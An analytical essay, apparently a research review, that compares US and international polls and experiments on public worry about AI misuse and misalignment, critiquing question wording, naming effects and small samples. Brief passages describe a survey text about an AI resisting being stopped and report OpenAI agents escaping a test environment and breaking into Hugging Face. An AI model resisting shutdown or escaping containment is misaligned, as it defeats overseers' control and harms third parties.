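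Some of the optimism may come from fear. Asterisk argues that outsiders can easily mistake fear for optimism in China, where many people remember losing their jobs, or seeing others lose theirs, in the 1990s. Someone who rushes to learn AI because he is afraid of losing his job will look like an enthusiast in a survey of AI use. This could plausibly explain how surveys miss worry about jobs, but it doesn't show that they also miss worry about catastrophe.

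People who trust their government to manage AI could also recognise the danger of losing control of it and still be hopeful. *Where are China's AI doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has warned that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", and that the government has ordered AI companies to adopt a wide range of guardrails. Other people might hesitate to tell a pollster that a technology their government promotes is harmful. A survey could separate these possibilities by asking how likely loss of control would be without government action, and then how likely it is with the rules in place.

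### Where data are missing

None of these surveys measures concern about either danger among the general public in China, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South and Southeast Asia. Pew's interviews in Argentina, India and Israel covered general attitudes and trust in regulators. Public First surveyed people in Nigeria, South Africa and Mexico, but its ranking covers AI development as a whole. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's nine-country *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* found support for safety testing in Japan in 2023, but people could want testing because they fear either danger or because they dislike wrong answers. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their five countries are a narrow sample of the world, weighted towards richer democracies.

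The larger gap in the survey data is on misuse. Even for Europe, none of the figures above measures worry about people using AI for mass harm. The closest are the British figures on deepfakes and cybercrime.

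## Worry about named dangers compared with worry about AI in general

More Americans worry about particular dangers from AI than think AI is bad for society overall. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, *AI*, 72% were concerned about AI leading to harmful weapons, while 46% expected its effects on society to be negative. Both answers can be sincere, because the first question is about one danger and the second is about everything AI does. But naming a danger may also increase reported worry, and psychologists have found similar effects since the 1980s.

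### General questions from five pollsters

In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of 3,488 adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% felt both equally, and 9% felt more excited. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its survey with Bentley University, the same share, 9%, thought AI did more good than harm, but only 39% thought it did more harm than good, and 52% chose "equal amounts".

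The 13-point difference between Pew's 52% and Gallup's 39% is probably because Pew asked how people feel about AI, while Gallup asked them to judge its effects. Someone who has read about AI scams but doesn't know how much good AI does can easily say she is more concerned than excited, but she has much less basis for saying that AI does more harm than good. Answer options and panel recruitment don't explain the difference, since both questions had a middle answer and both pollsters recruit their panels at random.

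The two series have also moved differently. Pew's "more concerned" share jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Gallup's "more harm" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. From 2023 to 2025, the share choosing "equal amounts" grew from 50% to 57% (Gallup, 2025). Fewer Americans in 2025 than in 2023 thought AI did more harm than good, but about as many were concerned about it.

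Other general questions give an even wider range of answers:

| Pollster, 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI's future effects on society | 46% | 17% | 31% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI's future effects on their own lives | 28% | 28% | 31% |
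| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Quinnipiac University Poll and YouGov both asked about people's own lives that spring, but the negative share was almost twice as large in Quinnipiac's poll. YouGov let people answer "neither positive nor negative", and many who chose that would probably have said "more harm" if they had to pick a side.

Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that surveys people about how companies behave, found in late April that 70% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years. Three weeks earlier, YouGov had found only 31% expecting positive effects. Just Capital's question had no middle answer, but that could not explain the whole difference. Even if everyone in YouGov's survey who chose the middle answer or was unsure had picked a positive one, the total would have been 56%. The five-year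 limit may also have raised Just Capital's figure, since it leaves out any disaster that people expect later. That figure had risen from 58% the previous autumn, while Gallup's respondents became more negative between 2025 and 2026.

### Why people can fear a danger without calling AI harmful

People can worry about a particular danger of AI and still think that AI does more good than harm, because they weigh its benefits against its harms only when asked about its overall effects. The same is true of technology in general. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 84% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, but only 26% thought its effects on society had been negative. At least 58% were therefore concerned about misinformation without judging technology's overall effects to be negative.

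For AI, the same subtraction gives smaller but still large groups. In YouGov's spring survey, 80% were concerned that AI would reduce human oversight of decisions, so at least 34% had this concern without expecting AI's effects on society to be negative. For harmful weapons, the minimum is 26%. These minimums are approximate because YouGov showed each person a random ten of its fifteen listed harms.

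Both the weapons figure and the 46% include milder answers ("somewhat concerned" and "somewhat negative"). Counting only the strongest answers still leaves a gap, with 44% very concerned about weapons and 24% expecting very negative effects.

General questions in the present tense will also miss worry about future dangers. Gallup asked whether AI *does* more harm than good, and a person who finds chatbots useful today but fears an AI-made pandemic in 2040 can truthfully answer "more good".

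General worry can also be high among people who do not fear catastrophe but expect AI to destroy jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 79% told Gallup they expected this within ten years. A general question is therefore a poor substitute for one about misuse or misalignment, whether general worry is high or low.

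### Clearer Thinking's study of 16 dangers

In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, recruited 403 Americans online in October 2025 and asked them about 16 dangers from AI. The dangers appeared one at a time in random order, and participants rated each one on a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" (0) to "extremely concerned" (4). The table lists the dangers from highest to lowest average score and adds how each relates to misuse and misalignment.

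| Rank | Danger | Relation to misuse and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Misuse, mostly short of catastrophe |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misuse, short of catastrophe |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse, possibly catastrophic |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | Neither |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Misuse in some cases |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Either |
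| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Gradual loss of control |
| 8 | Ideological bias | Neither |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Neither |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Neither |
| 11 | Inequality | Neither |
| 12 | People passing off AI work as their own | Neither |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Either |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Neither |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Neither |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | Neither |

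The top three dangers scored clearly higher than nearly all the others. The order from fourth to fifteenth is much less certain, because many of the margins of error overlapped. Only the suffering of AI systems scored clearly below the rest. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, ranked 13th, but its average score was above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

The ranking mainly shows worry about everyday misuse, which limits how far it supports Quinnipiac's finding that people worry more about human misuse than about AI acting on its own. The list had no item on biological weapons or attacks on power grids, so the study cannot show whether people fear catastrophic misuse more than superintelligence.

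The definitions may also have affected the order. Clearer Thinking described only superintelligence as "hypothetical", which people may have taken as a hint that they need not worry yet. In YouGov's list, by contrast, more people were very concerned about a decline in human oversight (57%), the item closest to loss of control, than about harmful weapons (44%) or AI making crime easier (39%). A decline in oversight is already easy to imagine, for instance at a bank that lets software decide on loans, and people can worry about it without thinking of an AI system that escapes its operators.

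All the personal characteristics together accounted for only 8% of the variation in people's average worry scores. Women and people who called themselves spiritual scored slightly higher. How much people said they knew about AI made no detectable difference, and neither did politics, although conservatives were a little less worried about inequality and discrimination. The political result may not have lasted, since 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans in YouGov's survey half a year later expected AI to affect society negatively, and the partisan gap on extinction was wide by September 2026.

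### Evidence for one underlying worry

People who worried about one of the 16 dangers tended to worry about the others. Travis M. reports that the correlations between pairs of dangers were all positive and averaged 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Clearer Thinking also ran a factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that could account for many answers at once, and found one dominant factor that explained about 50% of the variance. Travis M. takes this as evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI.

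The two numbers are nearly the same fact. If each of 16 items had a correlation of 0.48 with every other item, one common factor would account for about

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 0.51,

or 51% of the variance. The factor analysis therefore adds little to the average correlation, except to show that the dangers did not split into two or three large groups. People who feared misuse were not a separate camp from people who feared superintelligence.

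Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two items have in common. For a typical pair of dangers, the correlation is 0.48, so worry about one accounts for less than a quarter (0.48² = 0.23) of the variation in worry about the other. Some of the remaining variation reflects people's views about the specific danger, and some is noise, such as a person hesitating between "somewhat" and "moderately" and picking one at random.

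The common factor may not be entirely about AI either. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, and anxious people may worry about whatever a pollster names. All 16 questions used the same scale in the same direction, so these habits would make the answers correlate. Adding a few dangers unrelated to AI, such as food additives or plane crashes, would show how much this matters. If worry about plane crashes correlated with worry about deepfakes as strongly as worry about job losses did, the factor would be mostly a general tendency to worry.

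Still, the result affects how to read polls about a single danger. When 72% of respondents say they are concerned about AI leading to harmful weapons, some of that concern is probably unease about AI as a whole.

### Worry for society and worry for oneself

Before they saw the list, participants rated their concern about AI's effects on society and on their own lives. For society, 55% chose one of the two highest answers and 21% chose one of the two lowest. For their own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest and 36% one of the two lowest. Concern for society was about half a point higher on average. Of all participants, 43% were more concerned for society, 54% were equally concerned for both, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

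In YouGov's spring survey, the share expecting negative effects was likewise 18 points higher for society than for people's own lives.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few decades should be about as worried for themselves as for society. The 43% who were more worried for society probably had other harms in mind, such as misinformation or the loss of other people's jobs, or expected the worst to come after their lifetime. People also tend to think that misfortunes are more likely to happen to others. The 54% who gave equal ratings could include people who fear extinction, but they also include people who worry little about either themselves or society.

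### How large an effect the experiment could detect

Clearer Thinking also tested whether more detail raises worry. It randomly assigned 200 participants to read one sentence defining each danger, and 203 to read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text explained why a system told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, and ended with the possible extinction of all life on Earth. Average worry across the 16 dangers was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer texts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

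Travis M. concludes that extra detail does not meaningfully raise concern, and finds this reassuring for other surveys. But a small study can easily miss a small effect. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the smallest effect this one could reliably have found:

- **Spread of scores.** The median score was 2.63 and 75% of people scored above 2. In a bell-shaped distribution, a quarter of people fall more than 0.674 standard deviations below the middle, so one standard deviation is about (2.63 − 2) / 0.674 = 0.93 points.
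- **Standard error of the difference.** With groups of 200 and 203, this is 0.93 × √(1/200 + 1/203), or about 0.093 points.
- **Threshold for significance.** At the usual 5% level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 × 0.093, or about 0.18 points.
- **Smallest reliably detectable effect.** To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect must be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.093, or about 0.26 points.

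This assumes that both groups had the same spread and that scores roughly followed a bell curve, although the scores actually leaned towards the top of the scale. If the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 1.0, the last figure would be between 0.22 and 0.28.

A rise of 0.26 points would result if about one person in four moved up one step on every danger, and a rise of 0.14 if about one in seven did. If the true effect was 0.14, a study of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it significant, and a reliable test would have needed around 690 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.32, so the longer texts are unlikely to have moved more than a third of people up a step, but the result is consistent with either a modest effect or none.

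An average over 16 dangers could also hide a larger effect on one of them. The superintelligence text was written to alarm readers, while the text on discrimination included the counterargument that people are biased too and that their biases may be harder to fix. Anyone who was already "extremely concerned" could not give a higher answer.

More importantly, both groups read a sentence that named each danger. The experiment compared a short description with a long one, so it provides little evidence about the difference between naming a danger and not mentioning it.

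### Support theory

The best-known account of what naming does comes from research on probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore seem unequally likely. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. If A and B are the two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

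P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. The theory's main claim is that naming the parts of A usually increases its support. If A consists of two parts that do not overlap, A1 and A2, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Suppose a pollster asks how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. For one respondent, "catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 8, so her answer is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. If the pollster instead asks about a catastrophe "from people misusing AI or from AI pursuing its own goals", she considers the second possibility, which she had hardly thought about before. Each possibility now gets a support of 1.5, for a total of 3, and her answer rises to 3 / (3 + 8), or 27%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

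Naming the ways a catastrophe might be avoided has the opposite effect. If the pollster also mentioned that safeguards might work, that progress might stall or that governments might step in, support for "no catastrophe" might rise from 8 to 12, and her answer would fall back to 3 / (3 + 12), or 20%. Poll questions about AI usually describe the disaster but not how it might be avoided.

Experts also show this effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probability of two named illnesses and of "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with three more illnesses named. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the three added illnesses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. In another experiment, four groups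 of doctors each estimated the probability of a different outcome for a patient with a heart attack, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, yet the average probabilities added up to 164%.

Likewise, if one group estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI misuse and another estimated the probability of one from misalignment, their estimates could add up to more than a third group's estimate for AI catastrophe of any kind. Adding the results of separate polls would then overstate how likely the public thinks an AI catastrophe is.

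One objection is that respondents may take being asked about a possibility as a hint that it is plausible, as patients might when a doctor asks about an illness. Redelmeier and colleagues tested a version of this by giving medical students only two possibilities, that a patient would survive a hospital stay or die during it. Separate groups put these at 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If being asked about an outcome were enough to inflate its estimated probability, the total should have been well over 100%. However, *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some pairs of probabilities that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less. The formula above allows neither, so it is probably only an approximation, but the evidence that naming overlooked possibilities raises estimates does not depend on it.

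Naming a specific danger can raise respondents' answers without making them less accurate. A doctor who forgot about appendicitis can make a better judgment after being reminded of it, and the same may be true of a respondent who had never considered that an AI system might resist control. The formula describes how answers change but can't be used to tell which answer is closer to the truth.

The theory is also about probability, whereas most of the AI polls ask about concern. The effect may well carry over, because Redelmeier and colleagues found that it affected decisions. In their study, 32% of medical students recommended a brain scan when a case description mentioned several possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis.

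### Detailed scenarios and insurance against terrorism

Naming a danger can also produce a plainer contradiction, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood but 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

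Professional forecasters did worse. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the story easier to believe, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. They ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". Misuse scenarios usually come with a familiar motive, unlike misalignment scenarios, so poll questions that describe both in detail may raise the apparent likelihood of misuse more.

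People also make this mistake when deciding how much to pay for insurance. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found that people offered more for hypothetical flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, even though the second policy would pay out in every case the first one did and in many others. Presumably "terrorism" brought to mind a frightening picture that "any cause" did not.

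The insurance study is more like a poll about concern than the flood and invasion examples are, because willingness to pay reflects fear as well as probability. It suggests that polls might find more worry about terrorists using AI to make a virus than about AI causing mass death by any means. But the insurance purchases were hypothetical and unrelated to AI.

### "A technology" and AI in YouGov's surveys

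Two YouGov surveys from early 2026 allow a rough test. The first, from 18 February to 1 March, asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The second, a month later, asked 1,099 people the same question about AI. Since AI is a technology, concern in the first survey should be at least as high as in the second. Both surveys also asked whether the technology (AI in the second survey) would become more intelligent than people.

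| Answer | "A technology" | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 41% | 45% |
| Not very or not at all concerned | 45% | 38% |
| Not sure | 14% | 18% |
| It already is more intelligent than people, or is likely to become so | 65% | 54% |

The margins of error were 2.8 and 3.8 points, so the margin for a difference between the surveys is √(2.8² + 3.8²), or about 4.7 points. The seven-point difference in the share who were not concerned is larger than that, but the four-point difference in concern is not. Asking about AI instead of "a technology" seems to have left fewer people unconcerned, with about half of the difference going to concern and half to uncertainty.

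The wording may not explain the difference, because the earlier questions also differed. In the first survey, YouGov had asked about smartphones, sleep and dating, and about half of respondents called technology's effects on society positive. In the second, people had just rated a list of harms from AI. Either set of questions could have influenced answers to the question about extinction. The two samples had similar views of AI, with 43% in the first calling its effects on society so far negative and 46% in the second expecting negative effects.

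The answers to the question about intelligence, the only likelihood question in both surveys, don't fit a simple naming effect. The broader category got the higher figure by 11 points, as logic requires, so there is no sign of the conjunction fallacy. Some people may have been thinking of ordinary computers, since 19% said that a technology was already more intelligent than people and only 10% said so of AI.

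In 2023, YouGov found that 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. That is 25 points more than were concerned about "a technology" in 2026, although nuclear weapons are a technology too. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and fear of nuclear war is unlikely to have fallen that much in three years. Most likely, people who read "technology" in a survey about phones and the internet do not think of nuclear weapons.

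In that case, respondents have not made a mistake in reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman met the same problem when most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. They could not tell whether this was a fallacy or people had taken "teacher" to mean someone who teaches other subjects. Similarly, a person who takes "a technology" to mean consumer electronics can, without contradiction, worry more about AI than about "a technology".

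### Which differences reflect belief

The gap between general worry and worry about named dangers is mostly real, in that many people hold both views. In YouGov's survey, it ranges from 26 to 34 points for weapons and human oversight. The AI studies found much smaller naming effects, with a difference of four points between "a technology" and AI, and perhaps a seventh of a step on Clearer Thinking's scale. Neither effect is clearly distinguishable from chance, and even one twice as large would account for less than half of the gap. But neither study compared a question that named a danger with one that mentioned none, so naming a danger could have a larger effect.

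Differences within Clearer Thinking's study are also good evidence of what respondents believed, because the same people used the same scale throughout. They were more worried about misinformation than about superintelligence as the study defined it, and more worried for society than for themselves.

The increase in young adults' worry is probably also real, since it appears in answers to two differently worded questions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55% in Pew's surveys, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% in Gallup's.

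By contrast, the gap between Just Capital's 70% and YouGov's 31% is too large for people to have changed their minds within three weeks, so it must come mainly from how the two surveys asked their questions. The gap on extinction has the same cause. YouGov asked about concern, and 45% said they were concerned, while the question in Jain's report two months later was about likelihood, and 27% of voters called extinction likely.

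## Experiments on what news and arguments do to worry

Reading or hearing about an AI catastrophe makes people rate one as more plausible, at least in the short term. Researchers have found this by giving people headlines, articles or talks and then asking them about the danger. Few have checked whether the change lasts, and hardly any have compared the effects of messages about misuse with those of messages about misalignment.

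### Headlines about catastrophe and about present harms

Critics of talk about extinction often say it distracts people from the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

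Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with their opening lines, each group on a different topic: AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ among the three reading groups.

Participants then rated whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. Without the correction, three or four would have looked significant at the usual 5% level by chance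 alone.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, 1–5 scale | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

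The effect on worry about catastrophe is small, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. Some of it may come from reading any bad news about AI, since the comparison group read nothing.

Only the last row gives the critics any support. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction. In June, the difference was slightly positive. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for each estimate, so chance does not easily explain the gap between the two results. Their average is a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so any distraction effect is at most small.

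In all four groups of the June experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophic ones, and rated present harms as more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" with present harms, but they did not ask participants how concerned they were, and people can worry more about the less likely danger. The ten-year limit also excluded any catastrophe people expect later. The experiment does show that people find present harms more likely, even just after reading about catastrophe.

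Hoes and Gilardi also found that ratings of catastrophic and present harms formed two separate factors, whereas ratings of the 16 dangers in Clearer Thinking's study had one dominant factor. The two studies used different questions, so both findings could be right. People may have a general level of worry about AI and still judge the probability of each kind of harm separately.

The distraction argument is partly about institutions, which a survey of readers can't test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. A legislature has time for only a few AI bills a year, even if every member worries about both kinds of harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts the institutional version too.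 Critics say that talk of extinction has fed hype and investment, but the paper suggests that ChatGPT's success could have caused the investment, and that the investment could then have made people worry about extinction.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

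*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the event's audience. Before and after the event, people chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". They also said how confident they were in their answer and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

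Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This 20-point jump makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median can only move in whole ranges and a few people crossing the middle can shift it that far. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

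People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row covers only two people. The pattern in the other rows is plausible, since the arguments were newer to those people, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed her mind might well decide that she had known only a little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern.

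The audience was also very unusual. In a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, less than half the share in this audience before the talk. People who attend a talk about a book with that title may be easier to persuade than others, or they may already be so worried that their concern can't rise much further. The results don't show which, so we can't use them to predict how a less interested public would react.

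Without a control group, it is also impossible to tell how much of the 6 points came from the arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. People who answer the same question twice within two hours may also change their answer to show that they were listening. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the results from the remaining 89 would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Both authors took part in the event, one of them as the speaker.

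### Other tests without a control group

Earlier studies of news items had the same weakness. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of the danger, showed 500 American and Dutch participants an article or video about AI and extinction. According to Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023), their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, described in the Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item.

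Some studies ask people whether they have become more worried. Wilson had 100 people read about catastrophic risks for about three minutes, and 79% then said they were more concerned. This figure is probably too high, because participants may guess which answer the researcher hopes for and give it to be polite.

A small survey by AI Impacts, which also ran the large survey of AI researchers, suggests that such results can be misleading. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each participant estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments for worrying, and estimated it again. One of the eleven was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, yet participants rated it the third most compelling.

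The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points, compared with nearly 7 in the observatory's first study. 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, a gap that chance could produce in a sample of 500. In an earlier round, when the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them (21 against 7). Tests of one-sided messages may therefore overstate the effect of news stories and debates, which usually include some reply from the other side.

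### Misuse messages against misalignment messages

Nobody appears to have published a large experiment that randomly assigns people a message about either catastrophic misuse or misalignment and compares the effects. A few studies come close, and the misuse message did well in each.

In AI Impacts' survey, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including one about "catastrophic tools", raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new agents, such as capable AI systems with the wrong goals. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the margin of error for the share who raised their estimates is about 12 points, and the order of the arguments could easily have been different.

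Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed a larger sample, 1,063 Americans, on 20–21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second, weapons of mass destruction third and existential risk last. Support for the weapons messages came mostly from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The ranking only roughly compares misuse with misalignment, because weapons usually need someone to use them, but a message about extinction could bring either danger to mind.

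A third study suggests why misuse may be easier to communicate. Tabi Ward's honours project, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger from AI. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, even though it was invented and the rest were real news reports. The other dangers included deepfakes, harmful chatbots and biased facial recognition, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a story about an escaped AI system.

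These results fit Quinnipiac University Poll's finding that more people choose human misuse as the greater concern, but vividness could account for much of the advantage. In a fair test, both messages would describe the same number of deaths, at the same length and with the same kind of victim. It would also have to be large. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.1, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference between two messages requires

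2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.1² / 0.1² ≈ 1,900 people in each group.

The newest evidence is on misalignment, but it comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which groups of liberal and conservative men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script was instead about how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

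Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and did not publish the number of participants or name a sponsor, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, expert warnings were also weak in AI Impacts' survey, where the argument from expert opinion did worst. It may have done badly there because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which, as one reader of the post pointed out, was lower than many participants' starting estimates.

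### The case for stressing near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should campaign on jobs, children and relationships instead. Politicians act on issues that voters rank highly, and voters rank AI low. Warnings of extinction have not changed this, they argue, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot much more easily than a runaway superintelligence.

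Besides the message test, Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google search data. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after prominent warnings in 2023, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of a teenager's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers concede that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting political action, and that nobody has tested the three psychological explanations on AI.

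The message test asked respondents to pick the best and worst of four messages, so it shows only how strong each message is compared with the others. Existential risk could come last even if it would move many people to act, and jobs could come first even if they would move hardly anyone. Respondents also judged for themselves which messages would make them act, and nobody checked what they did. The dummy argument about music shows that people can find a message compelling without changing their minds much. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

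Three messages per theme is also very few. One badly received line about AI as a therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and the extinction theme might have placed higher with three better-written messages.

The claim that people shut out reminders of death also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, in which headlines about catastrophe made people rate it as more plausible. Campaigners could reply that believing in a danger is easier than doing something about it. The Argument's poll supports this reply, since most voters who thought extinction likely did not rank AI among their top two issues.

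### Whether near-term campaigns lead to the right rules

The main objection to campaigning on near-term harms is that it may win rules that do nothing about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk, warning that such campaigns could stall at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. They hope instead for testing before release, independent audits, developer liability and whistleblower protection, all of which could first address worries about children and later cover larger dangers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one lasting agenda.

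Whether this works depends on details that voters seldom see. An auditor who checks how a chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers may not check whether it can help someone grow a virus. A law on products sold to the public might also miss systems still inside a company, such as the OpenAI agents that came out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. But a regulator that already has staff, a budget and legal access to AI models could take on new dangers much faster than one created after a disaster.

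In Hoes and Gilardi's study, warnings about catastrophe did not clearly reduce concern about present harms, which weakens the case for choosing only one kind of message. But campaigns have limited money and airtime, and a survey experiment would not measure how much promoting one message takes away from the other.

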